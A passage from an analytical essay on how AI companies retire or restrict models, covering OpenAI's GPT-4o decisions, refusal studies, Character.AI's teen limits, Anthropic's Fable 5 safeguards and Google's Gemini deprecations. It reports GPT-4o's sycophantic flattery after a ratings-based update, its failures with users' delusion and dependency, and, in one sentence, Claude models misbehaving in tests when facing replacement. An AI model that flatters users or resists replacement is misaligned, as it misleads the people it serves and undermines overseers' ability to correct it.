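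Whether people believed the system used their feedback had no significant effect on their trust in it or on how accurate they thought it was. The type of feedback had no significant effect on trust in this experiment either, although according to the abstract, giving feedback lowered trust. But people who had to redraw the boxes around faces thought the system had changed for the worse, compared with people who only marked each result right or wrong. In two further experiments, on sorting passages from textbooks, giving feedback again had no significant effect on trust.

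This is weak evidence against the value of voice. If the groups were of similar size, the first experiment could reliably detect an effect only if it was at least about half a standard deviation, roughly three times the effect of the police script in Queensland. Two of its four groups also came from an earlier experiment, so the researchers did not randomly assign everyone at the same time. The participants who supposedly taught the system were only moderately convinced that it used their feedback correctly, rating this belief at 4.7 out of 7.

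Correcting an error differs from arguing against a decision. The students in Lind, Kanfer and Earley's experiment had views about a target about to be imposed on them, while Honeycutt and colleagues' participants were fixing mistakes for a system in which they had no stake, and they got no reply. A chatbot's thumbs-down button is much closer to correcting errors in this way than to a consultation, so a company should not expect it to make retiring a model seem fairer.

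### Explaining refusals

Refusals resemble unpopular safety changes in that the system denies users something they ask for. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions each, with answers that were true, false or missing. Participants saw zero, two or four refusals, depending on their group. The AI either gave no reason for refusing or said that it had found too little or conflicting information.

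When people saw two refusals, giving reasons raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When they saw four, it raised satisfaction only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. The benefit of an explanation may fade quickly with repetition. But the experiment used only two reasons, so people who saw four refusals read each reason twice and may have just tired of the wording. An AI company that defends every retirement with the words "limited usage" could have the same problem.

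People liked refusals less than false answers, even when the AI gave a reason for refusing and although they recognized that the false answers were less accurate than the true ones. This fits the evidence from Sweden that the outcome matters more than the procedure. However, the reasons were excuses, since the AI said that it could not answer, whereas a safety refusal usually needs a justification. Nahar and colleagues measured satisfaction with the AI's answers, and no company policy was in dispute.

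*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied safety refusals. Its 480 participants put requests to chatbots on subjects such as offensive language and privacy, after reading that their motive was either innocent or harmful. The chatbot complied, refused flatly, refused with a reason, suggested something safer, or gave a general answer without saying that it was withholding anything. According to Nahar and colleagues, participants viewed explained refusals more favorably than flat ones but still preferred full answers.

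The vague answer did best among the alternatives to full compliance and reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. This is awkward for anyone who wants companies to be open about safety limits, because the vague answer pleases people partly by hiding the limit. Zheng and colleagues recorded each reaction immediately, so they could not tell whether people would lose trust if they later learned that the chatbot had held something back.

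This study comes closer than the others to measuring acceptance, since participants judged how the chatbot should have responded and whether it had handled the ethical issue appropriately. But those are opinions about one reply, and someone could approve of a particular refusal while denying that the company should set the rules, or the reverse.

### A test during a real retirement

None of these experiments randomly varied voice, notice or stated reasons during an actual model withdrawal. A company could do so without changing who loses the model or when. For example, if OpenAI were considering retiring a popular model, it could tell all of the model's regular users and invite a random half to comment before it decided. The other half would get the same early notice without the invitation.

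The company would have to be willing to change its plans in response to the comments. Otherwise it would be testing pseudo-voice, where people are asked for opinions that won't be considered. It could keep the comparison fair by applying the final decision to everyone. If the comments led it to postpone the retirement by three months, both halves would keep the model for three more months, and any difference between them would still come from having had a say. People who commented would also get a summary of the main objections with a reply to each.

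When it announced the decision, the company could separately vary how fully it explained its reasons, as Greenberg did with the smoking ban. Half of each group would read a short statement of the reasons, and the other half would read a full account with evidence and an acknowledgment of what users were losing. Everyone would get a true reason. To test the length of notice, the company would also have to tell some users the final date 60 days ahead and others 14 days ahead, then withdraw the model for all of them on the same day.

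Users would compare messages online, which would make the groups more alike and hide part of any effect. Assigning whole workplaces or language communities to the same message would reduce this problem but require more people. If users were assigned individually, an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would require about 1,600 completed surveys per group. If one user in ten replied, the company would have to invite 16,000 per group, which is easy for a product with millions of users.

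The surveys should include separate questions on whether people accept the decision, whether they think the company was entitled to make it, whether they trust the company, and how good they think the replacement is. The company could count complaints and cancellations for everyone, including those who don't answer the survey. It should repeat the measurements after several months and analyze the heaviest users of the old model separately. Keeping the same groups through the next model retirement would show whether the benefit of a fair procedure lasts.

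## OpenAI's decisions about GPT-4o, 2025 to 2026

Without such a test, the nearest substitute is to compare real decisions. OpenAI made four decisions about GPT-4o in less than ten months and handled each differently.

GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024 and remained so for 451 days, longer than any other model except the original, according to Wu. OpenAI showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to the model on their choices, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima as *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model*. OpenAI did not always explain what an update had changed. In August 2024 it wrote in its release notes that it would like to tell users exactly how the latest version's responses differed, but that how to measure and describe such changes was still a research problem.

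### The flattering update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI wrote in its release notes that an update had made GPT-4o "more proactive" and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes. The update also made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. When one user asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most moral people ever to live, ChatGPT answered that they might be closer to that than they realized.

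OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces GPT-4o's sycophancy partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI launched it. None of the company's pre-launch checks tested specifically for sycophancy.

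Users therefore had a lot of influence over this update through their ratings of single replies, but nobody asked them whether they wanted a model that agreed with them more often. A company that treats ratings as consultation could easily misread what its users want.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided the update was a failure. It rewrote the system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day. The company said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and thanked the people who had spoken up. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) called this explanation "relatively thin" but thought it notable that OpenAI had published one at all.

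OpenAI published a fuller account on May 2, in which it admitted that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. It promised to communicate future updates "whether 'subtle' or not," to explain their known limitations, and in some cases to let volunteers test them early.

OpenAI didn't warn users about the rollback either, but few people would want a company to delay undoing a mistake. The rollback gave the people who had complained what they wanted, so any satisfaction they felt would be weak evidence about whether the procedure was fair.

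### The removal of August 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. Each ChatGPT account lost GPT-4o and seven other older models when it received GPT-5. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no transition period, and the notice he quotes is a release note from the day of the launch. Old conversations reopened in the closest GPT-5 equivalent. Developers could still use the older models through the API.

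Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained the decision afterward in an interview with Heath (2025), in *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*. He said that OpenAI had wanted to make ChatGPT simpler for its 700 million weekly users, most of whom only ever used the default model, and that it "definitely wasn't a cost thing." Users had repeatedly told OpenAI that they would love to have the model chosen for them. So OpenAI had listened mainly to average users, and it was surprised by how attached others were to GPT-4o.

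The protest quickly led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o, but only for paying users. On August 8, as complaints filled a question-and-answer session on Reddit, chief executive Sam Altman wrote "ok, we hear you all on 4o" and said the model would return for Plus subscribers. By August 12, all paying users could select it again. One free user wrote in a forum thread titled *OpenAI is taking GPT-4o away from me despite promising they wouldn't* that limited access would have been fine, but not complete removal.

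In a post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, Altman called the sudden removal "a mistake." Turley called it "a miss," but also told Heath that use of ChatGPT had gone up since the launch, so a company watching only total usage would have seen no sign of trouble.

### Routing sensitive conversations, September 2025

On September 2, according to Windows Report's *ChatGPT to Route Sensitive Conversations to Reasoning Models*, OpenAI announced that it would soon also use routing to send conversations showing signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Wu notes that OpenAI's post already contained the words "regardless of which model a person first selected." A careful reader could have inferred that choosing GPT-4o would no longer guarantee getting it.

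Late on September 25, users began to notice that they were getting replies from models they had not chosen, while the menu still showed their choice (update to the web page *ChatGPT 4o already back for Plus users*, 2025). On September 27, Turley confirmed on X that OpenAI had "started testing a new safety routing system," which could switch models for a single message when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

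Subscribers could not turn the routing off. One subscriber quoted in Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* called the model menu "basically UI theater." Another paying user wrote in a forum post, *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, that support staff had described a safety test, but the user suspected a bug that the staff didn't know about. The staff were right, but nothing on the screen confirmed their explanation.

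OpenAI announced the routing of sensitive conversations in a blog post, and explained the reasons for it, 23 days before users noticed anything. It had apparently promised only that the routing would start soon. The blog was also a poor place for the news, because most ChatGPT users probably don't read it. OpenAI did not mention the routing in its model release notes until October 3, a week after the complaints began.

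The scope of the routing was also unclear. The Decoder observed that OpenAI had first described a safeguard for "acute distress" and that Turley's statement extended it to anything sensitive or emotional. The difference may be smaller, since Wu describes the September 2 post as covering some sensitive conversations, and OpenAI's October note mentions acute distress only as an example. Still, a reader who was not in distress could easily have concluded that the change would not affect them. The Decoder also reported one user's technical analysis, in which the system often rerouted harmless personal messages and questions about the model's own persona, though one user's tests can't show how common this was.

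OpenAI had also raised expectations in August, when, according to Platformer, Altman said that ChatGPT would begin to display which model was answering, but in September users still had to ask. OpenAI may have had a good reason not to label each switch, because a notice that a message had triggered a safety system might upset someone already in distress. But although OpenAI disclosed the policy publicly, it left the people affected to discover it themselves, when it could have told all users within ChatGPT before turning the system on.

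### The retirement of February 2026

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini from ChatGPT on February 13, the same day as the previously announced retirement of GPT-5. This time OpenAI gave its reasons in advance. It said it had brought GPT-4o back partly because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as "creative ideation" to other models. It added that their feedback had since shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI acknowledged that the loss would "feel frustrating for some users."

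To Vima reported that people inside OpenAI had worked on the wording so that it would respect users. OpenAI also said it had consulted its council of well-being advisers on how to support people attached to its models. Its help page *What to expect when models change* directed anyone emotionally affected by the transition to further support, including crisis resources in ChatGPT.

But the announcement did not invite comments on the date, and OpenAI kept to it even though more than 20,000 people signed petitions. The date, February 13, is the day before Valentine's Day, and many users said the timing felt like a cruel joke on people who had romantic relationships with the model. If OpenAI had asked a few dozen of these users beforehand, it would probably have learned this and could have chosen another day.

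Some users seem to have missed the announcement. In a forum post titled *Request for transparency + model choice after removal of GPT-4o*, one complained that there had been no notice inside the app, and asked for warnings in ChatGPT, legacy access for paying users, and documentation of how safety training affects a model's tone.

Subscribers could choose a "Friendly" style for the newer models and adjust how warm and enthusiastic they were. OpenAI said business, enterprise and education customers could also keep using GPT-4o until April 3 in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose.

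The API let users keep the version of GPT-4o they knew for only four days after it left ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote in January that there were no changes to the API "at this time," but it had told developers in November that it would remove "chatgpt-4o-latest," the API version that followed the one in ChatGPT, on February 17. Only older dated snapshots remained, although OpenAI had said in March 2025 that it planned to bring its latest improvements to a dated version "in the coming weeks."

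The table compares the four decisions.

| | April 2025 rollback | August 2025 removal | September 2025 routing | February 2026 retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | An earlier version replaced the flattering update | GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o | Other models answered some messages | GPT-4o left ChatGPT for good |
| Notice | None | None before launch day | Blog post 23 days before users noticed | 15 days |
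| Stated reason | The update was too flattering | Fewer models to choose from | Extra care with sensitive topics | 0.1% daily use, better replacements |
| Chance to be heard first | Complaints about the update | None on this decision | None on this decision | None on the date, but earlier feedback shaped the replacements |
| Choice left to users | None | None, then GPT-4o for paying users | No way to turn it off | Newer models with tone settings, older versions in the API |
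| Company's response | Two public explanations and new promises | Reversal within about a day, admission of a mistake | Confirmation on X, routing continued | Acknowledged frustration, kept the date |

Between August and January, OpenAI became better at giving notice and reasons, but users had less success in changing its decisions. It gave in to them in August, when its stated aim was simplicity, but not over routing, when its aim was safety. The January decision to retire GPT-4o is harder to classify because OpenAI gave no safety reason for it.

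### Whether the reasons were consistent

OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025 to simplify ChatGPT and in February 2026 because few people used it and better replacements existed. These reasons differ but are consistent. GPT-4o had been the default until August, so OpenAI could not plausibly have cited low use then. When Altman brought the model back that month, he wrote that the company would "watch usage to determine how long to support it," and in January OpenAI applied that test.

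OpenAI had never said how low usage would have to fall, though, and the 0.1 percent figure makes the group look smaller than it was. According to To Vima, only people who paid at least $20 a month could use GPT-4o, and they had to pick it from a submenu for every new chat. If one ChatGPT user in twenty paid for access (a hypothetical figure), 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who could choose the model. The total could have been hundreds of thousands of people. Usage was also low partly because OpenAI had put the model behind a paywall and a submenu.

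OpenAI's claim that better replacements were "now in place" addressed the main complaint from August, that GPT-5 lacked GPT-4o's warmth. Many GPT-4o fans disagreed, and their preference for talking to it could not be refuted by pointing to higher scores or new tone settings.

Safety may have been a third reason. People briefed on the decision told the Journal what OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings: they were dropping GPT-4o partly because they found its potential for harm difficult to contain, and they preferred to move users to safer alternatives. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* contrasts this account with the official explanation, but it relies on the Journal's report and is not independent confirmation.

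Other evidence makes the Journal's account plausible. Shortly before the August removal, OpenAI admitted in a post that Willison quotes that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize "signs of delusion or emotional dependency." In an October livestream, Altman said the model was "causing some users harm." In *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire “Reckless” Model Linked to Deaths*, Dupré (2026) reported the retirement alongside several wrongful-death suits. Soon afterward, a California judge consolidated 13 cases against OpenAI over suicides, attempted suicides, mental breakdowns and at least one killing.

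Even so, OpenAI's announcement gave no safety reason for retiring GPT-4o. On its help page, OpenAI mentioned safety only as one of the things it considers whenever it changes models. If the Journal is right, the reasons OpenAI gave users were true but incomplete. OpenAI may have worried that plaintiffs would quote an admission about safety in court, or that people who loved the model would take it as an insult.

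OpenAI's explanation would have been stronger if it had cited safety. In Folger and Cropanzano's terms, users wanted to know whether OpenAI *should* have removed the model, and low usage is a weak reason to someone who uses it every day. Citing safety would also have helped to explain the short notice, since OpenAI's rules for developers allow faster retirement on safety grounds. But OpenAI would then have had to explain why business customers could keep GPT-4o for another seven weeks.

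### What executives promised about notice

OpenAI's executives made several statements about the future of GPT-4o after they restored it.

- On August 12, 2025, Altman wrote on X, "If we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice."
- Turley told Heath that, if OpenAI ever retired GPT-4o, it would want to give people "a heads up on when and how," as it did in the API and for enterprise customers.
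- In late October Altman said that paying adults would keep access to GPT-4o, at least for now.
- On November 12, in the announcement OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025), the company gave GPT-5 three more months as a legacy model and said that this did not affect other legacy models. It promised to communicate future retirements "clearly and with plenty of advance notice."

None of these statements guaranteed that GPT-4o would stay or specified a number of days' notice. Read literally, Turley's commitment was met, because users learned when and how the model would go. Whether 15 days was "plenty" depends on the comparison. It was about a sixth of the notice given to GPT-5's users, who had 93 days between the November announcement and the retirement, and to developers using chatgpt-4o-latest, who had 91. Turley had mentioned the API as a template for how OpenAI would treat ChatGPT users. Platformer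 had argued in August that people deserve at least several months' notice, unless there is a risk of catastrophic harm.

The November announcement was the most misleading for someone planning ahead. It said that GPT-5's retirement would not affect other legacy models, so a subscriber could reasonably have expected GPT-4o to outlast GPT-5, but both left ChatGPT on the same day. OpenAI may have changed its plans between November and January, but in November it was already winding down GPT-4o in at least one of its products. It told developers that month that it would drop chatgpt-4o-latest, on a date that turned out to be four days after GPT-4o left ChatGPT.

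In the forum thread from August 2025, one user claimed a stronger promise, writing that OpenAI had "officially assured me in writing" in June that GPT-4o would remain available after GPT-5 came out. Nothing in the thread confirms this, and a reply from a support agent or an automated system might not have reflected company policy. But someone who believed they had such a promise would feel cheated as well as disappointed.

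After February, OpenAI gave longer notice when it retired GPT-4.5 and o3 from ChatGPT. The protests may have influenced this, but OpenAI has not said so in its release notes.

### Respect

OpenAI's official statements about GPT-4o were mostly polite. Other remarks were not.

Wu reports that OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the demonstration that launched GPT-5. The presenters probably meant this as a joke, but users were about to lose the model without warning, and some of them confided in it daily. *ChatGPT’s model picker is back, and it’s complicated* reports that a few days later, as OpenAI worked to make GPT-5 warmer, Altman wrote that the new personality should be "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o." He was criticizing the model, but users who liked it could take the remark as a criticism of their taste.

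The harshest remark came from a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts on X as "roon." On November 6, 2025, he called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and added, "I hope it dies soon." An aligned model behaves as its developers and users intend. The original post had since disappeared, so Wu found the quotation in material from the time. Wu confirmed roon's job from a list of signatories who had to prove where they worked.

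The post was one employee's opinion, and a company can't control everything its staff write. But it was published less than three months before OpenAI announced the retirement, and it gave a reason, poor alignment, that the announcement left out. Users who remembered it had grounds to suspect that OpenAI had not given all its reasons. Rodell and Colquitt found that employees' earlier experience of a supervisor shaped how fairly they later felt treated. Similarly, users who had seen an OpenAI employee wish the model dead might have taken the sympathetic announcement in January as public relations. Wu treats such remarks as part of the controversy but does not measure how much they affected users' trust.

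### Why the comparison cannot isolate the effect of procedure

OpenAI's procedure was better in January than in August. It gave users 15 days' notice instead of none, and it explained its reasons and acknowledged their loss before it happened. Yet posts under the protest's hashtag peaked around the February retirement, according to Wu. Taken alone, this would suggest that a fairer procedure made people angrier.

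But paying users lost GPT-4o for good in February, whereas in August they had gone without it for a few days at most. The group of people using it had also changed. In August GPT-4o was the default model, and many of the people who lost it had never chosen it. By January the remaining users paid for it and selected it again for every new chat. The average user in January was therefore likely to mind losing it much more than the average user in August, even if nobody's feelings had changed.

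These users also had older grievances, having already lost the model once and found other models answering messages they had meant for GPT-4o. They had heard promises of plenty of notice. They had also seen OpenAI reverse itself within a day of a protest, so they had reason to think another might work, and two weeks' notice gave them time to organize.

After an announcement in January, OpenAI retired GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini on the same day and with the same notice, but the Journal's report on users' grief and petitions was about GPT-4o. Since the procedure was the same for all four, attachment to a model evidently matters a great deal. The comparison doesn't show how GPT-4o's users would have reacted to three months' notice or a consultation.

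Scoring the four decisions more carefully would not show how much procedure affects acceptance. The formula that relates acceptance to outcome and procedure has four unknown values, and attachment and earlier grievances add at least two more. Four decisions provide only four equations, so the formula can generally fit all of them exactly whether procedure has a large effect or none.

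## Retirements and safety restrictions at other companies

Character.AI, Anthropic and Google have also restricted or withdrawn models. In one case, Anthropic restricted the same model openly for some requests and secretly for others, which allows a closer comparison of procedures.

### Character.AI and teenagers

Character.AI runs an app in which people chat with AI characters that they or other users have created. On October 29, 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25, giving them up to 27 days' notice. Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* reported that the company would first limit these users to two hours of chat a day, then lower the limit over the following weeks. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, lists the restriction as in force from November 25, so the company evidently met its deadline.

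Character.AI said regulators and news reports had raised questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly," according to K-12 Dive. This answered the objection that the company could have tightened its filters instead. But several lawsuits had also accused the company of endangering children, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, and it did not mention them in the explanation K-12 Dive quotes.

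The company said it had received feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents, but it did not list teenagers among them. Teenagers could still use the characters to make videos, stories and streams, though those who had confided in a character every evening might find this a poor substitute.

Child safety advocates praised the decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025), but it raised questions about how the company would check people's ages. Character.AI planned to use its own software and outside services such as Persona. TechBriefly (2025) reported that the company might turn to facial recognition and government ID if those failed. Some adults would therefore have to prove their age because of a rule meant for children.

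### Open and hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with automated checks on every request. If someone asks for help with an attack tool or certain virology work, for example, a weaker model from Anthropic's Opus series usually answers instead. This is routing, like OpenAI's handling of sensitive conversations, but users can see it happen. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, users get a notice of the switch and a label on the reply naming the model that wrote it. The model menu then shows Opus for the rest of the conversation, but users can switch back at any time. They can also turn off automatic switching. A blocked request then pauses the conversation until they edit the request or send it to a weaker model themselves.

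Anthropic has been open about the checks' mistakes. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it wrote that it deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, because a wide safety margin catches more of the dangerous ones. It said it had understood that this would frustrate users. On its help page, the company advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research and explains that a file or search result can trigger a block even if the user typed nothing suspicious.

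Users get more information about blocks than ways to contest them. They can report a mistaken block, and Anthropic says such reports help it narrow the checks, but the help page does not describe an individual appeal. Security professionals can apply for verified status, but only on Opus. Some users are also charged for mistaken blocks. When the biology check blocks a request before any reply, Anthropic charges for that request and then separately for the answer from Opus. It says charging for blocked requests disrupts coordinated attacks on the safeguards.

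When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic did not tell users if it restricted their requests about developing advanced AI models. The model still answered, but Anthropic deliberately made the answers less useful. Fortune (2026) reported that the company disclosed this in its system card, the technical document published with the model, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Critics objected that users should either get what they asked for or be told that they wouldn't. According to WinBuzzer (2026), researchers also worried that someone testing Fable 5 could unknowingly measure the weakened answers, which would distort the evaluation.

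Within two days Anthropic had apologized and promised to make the restriction visible. In a statement that frb posted in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the company explained that people can probe visible safeguards, so making them robust takes time. It said hidden ones could be narrower, which had let it release the model quickly with very few false alarms. From then on, it would send flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and tell the user every time. The restriction remained, and WinBuzzer noted that visible safeguards might block more legitimate requests while Anthropic improved them.

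On June 12, three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone. The US government had ordered it to block foreign nationals' access to the model immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It restored access on July 1. Unlike in most safety decisions, the company had little choice. Luka was also under a government order when it changed Replika, but it left many users guessing about the reason. Anthropic published a long account of the order on June 30, which said it had added a stricter check to address the government's concerns and that this check would interrupt more ordinary coding and debugging.

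Anthropic updated its biology check in August. It defended its cautious approach to biology by saying that misuse could be catastrophic. In September it launched Fable 5.1, promising relaxed safeguards, according to The AI Downside's *‘Absolutely Horrendous’* (2026), a collection of users' complaints. One commenter quoted there called Fable "nerfed" and "useless," while another called it "extraordinarily useful."

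### Claude for adults only

Anthropic's consumer terms already required users to be at least 18 in June 2026, although Claude became unavailable to minors in September, according to The AI Downside's *‘I’ll Simply Cancel’* (2026). Gizmodo reports that the company announced in December 2025 that it would flag users it suspected of being under 18 and deactivate their accounts. In April 2026, Gizmodo reports, it said it would ask some users for a photo of an identity document and a live selfie. A 16-year-old could therefore have known for months that their account was at risk, although many people seem to have noticed the rule only in September.

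Anthropic was vague about whom it would ask for ID. Its revised privacy policy, published a month before it took effect on July 8, allows checks "in certain circumstances" to keep its services "safe and secure." Techzine pointed out that Anthropic did not explain those circumstances and suggested that it might want to bring back Fable 5 by checking users' nationality. Gizmodo replied that the plans were much older than the export order. Anthropic could have prevented the confusion with a brief explanation.

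The reasons for the age rule may also seem inconsistent. In August 2026 Anthropic still let other organizations offer its models to minors if they added safeguards such as age verification and content filters. It argued that these organizations best understood how people used their products. This policy is compatible with barring minors from Claude itself, but a teenager who had lost an account might wonder why the same model was considered safe in another organization's app.

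The AI Downside collected reactions from Hacker News, a technology forum. One subscriber wrote that if Anthropic demanded ID, "I'll simply cancel and use an open model." Another did not want to give the company their name and address, which it could not otherwise work out. They worried about how Anthropic would enforce the rule, but did not dispute that the company should keep children out.

### Anthropic's promises about retired models

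In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and nobody can run the model without them. The company also promised to interview each model when it retires it and to record any preferences the model expresses, but it did not promise to act on them.

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* gives several reasons for these promises. Users value particular models, and researchers want to study old ones. Some Claude models had also misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, and Anthropic thinks it possible, though speculative, that models have interests of their own.

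Users gain little from the promises in the short term. Anthropic could bring a retired model back, but until it does, the preserved weights don't help someone who misses the model. The interviews are mainly for safety and for the models' own sake, and the company made no promise to consult users. Users benefited indirectly from a trial interview with Claude Sonnet 3.6, whose answers included a request for more support for people attached to retiring models, and Anthropic then published a page of guidance for them. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the company for going further than any other lab that he knew of, but wanted it to find practical ways to preserve some access.

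Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to everyone with a paid plan, and to developers on request. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company did this because many users loved the model and its character made it interesting to study. Anthropic also began publishing weekly essays by the model, mainly to respect its preferences, since it had expressed interest during its interview in sharing its "musings". The company did not promise the same for other models or set a level of use that would qualify them, so fans of another model cannot tell whether it will get the same treatment.

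Anthropic's notice periods for retiring models have become shorter. It promises developers at least 60 days' notice. It gave between 76 and 189 days in its four retirement announcements between January and October 2025, and 60 to 62 days in the six since then. However, it also publishes a tentative earliest retirement date for each current model, which for its newest models is a year after release. Developers who start using one of these newer models can therefore plan further ahead than the notice period alone would allow.

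### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google kept Gemini 2.5 Pro available for longer than it had first indicated, but repeatedly changed what it told users. In December 2025, the Chinese version of its retirement list, *Gemini 弃用*, gave June 2026 as the earliest retirement date. By May, Google Cloud gave the date as "not before October 16, 2026." Google also ended free access in AI Studio, its website for trying out models. A reply in the forum thread *Are Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash now paid models* explained that this would save computing power for other models.

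Then developers with new projects began to get an error message that the model was "no longer available to new users." In *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"*, the developer c-endo complained that Google's documentation did not mention this limit. The reply on Google's forum said that the company was reserving the 2.5 models for people who had already used them, to maintain capacity, and that the models were "not deprecated." Google put the same explanation in its public changelog on September 18. The forum reply recommended models that Google had superseded in July, so users had probably been running into the limit for about two months before the changelog entry.

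One user noticed that Google had removed Gemini 2.5 Pro's shutdown date from its list, and called the company "consumer friendly." But on November 2, 45 days after the changelog entry, Google deprecated the model. It gave 29 days' notice that requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro would automatically go to Gemini 3.8 Flash from December 1. Google gave no reason in the announcement, which Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* reproduces.

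Google's notice has varied widely between models. It gave 103 days' notice for Gemini 2.0 Flash. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash in August 2026, then announced a replacement on October 8 and began sending requests for the older model to the newer one, with no advance warning in the changelog.

When Anthropic retires a model, requests to it fail. Google's approach of redirecting requests to another model can keep a program running even if its owner missed the announcement. But Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026), written for developers, argued that this was worse than a shutdown, because a failure is obvious on the first day, while a rerouted program may keep working with different answers and at a different price. Google had earlier redirected a dated preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without warning. In the thread *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real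 People Are Suffering*, one person wrote that the unexpected change harmed people who depended on a stable version.

Some users were as attached to Gemini 2.5 Pro as others had been to GPT-4o. In *Please reconsider the deprecation of Gemini 2.5 Pro API*, a developer using the model to write a horror game described feeling anxious every day about its approaching end. A novelist replied that no prompt could recreate the way the model read ambiguity and atmosphere, and asked for legacy access while Google tested its successors for "creative continuity." In another thread, *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, a user compared Google's plans with OpenAI's two weeks' notice for GPT-4o and complained that the people affected had no say. A reply directed the user to Google's feedback form.

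### Whether better procedures went with milder protest

| Decision | Notice | Reason given | Voice beforehand | Choice left to users | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for teenagers | Up to 27 days, with a falling daily limit | Possible harm to teenagers | Regulators, experts and parents | Videos, stories and streams | Praise from child safety advocates, doubts about age checks |
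| Fable 5, visible switching | At launch and at every switch | Risk of cyberattacks and bioweapons | None announced | Switch back, edit the request or turn switching off | Scattered complaints |
| Fable 5, hidden weakening | System card only | Fast release with few false alarms | None announced | None | Backlash, then visible switching within days |
| Claude for adults only | Age limit in the terms by June, ID policy a month ahead | Keeping services "safe and secure" (ID checks) | None announced | Other organizations' products | Threats to cancel over ID checks |
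| Claude Opus 3 retired | 189 days | Cost and complexity of keeping old models | An interview with the model | Continued access on paid plans | Praise for the wider preservation policy |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro retired | 29 days, after conflicting signals | Capacity at first, then none | None announced | Newer models | Pleas and complaints on Google's forum |

Character.AI's gradual restriction won praise, while Anthropic's hidden one caused a backlash. Most of these differences in reaction have plausible explanations other than better procedures leading to milder protest.

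Wide agreement that children need protection could explain much of the reaction to the two age limits. The advocates who praised Character.AI might have praised even a ban that began overnight. Anthropic explained itself less clearly than Character.AI did, yet the adults who complained about Claude's age limit mostly objected to showing ID. The praise for Character.AI also came from people who had lost nothing, and teenagers who lost a favorite character may have felt very differently.

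Opus 3's retirement is also a poor test of whether longer notice makes users less upset. Anthropic gave more than twelve times the notice that OpenAI gave GPT-4o's users in 2026, but it also let paying users keep the model. If those users were calmer, continued access may be the reason.

Gemini 2.5 Pro may even be a counterexample. Google gave contradictory signals and short final notice, but the forum threads about the model drew only a few replies each, whereas more than 20,000 people signed petitions for GPT-4o. Gemini's users may have protested elsewhere. Fewer people were probably attached to Gemini 2.5 Pro, too, especially since Google had closed it to new users.

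People also react differently to losing a feature than to never having had it. Fable 5 was new, so its visible checks did not remove anything users had already enjoyed in that model. In October 2026, by contrast, Google removed its Pro models from a $4.99-a-month plan that had included them. Walker (2026), in *Survey shows Google's recent Gemini downgrade isn't going down well*, reported a poll in which many readers of the technology site Android Authority disliked AI, but far more disliked Google taking away features they already had. Readers chose whether to vote, so the poll is weak evidence about Google's customers as a whole.

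The hidden and visible limits on Fable 5 are the best comparison, because the company, model and launch date were the same. The hidden limits affected only about 3 requests in 10,000. The visible ones probably affected many more, since Anthropic told people to expect frequent switching in cybersecurity and blocked a large share of biology questions. Yet the hidden limits caused the outcry. Critics wanted Anthropic to disclose restrictions, even though this could cause more false alarms, which suggests they cared about transparency as well as the number of blocked requests.

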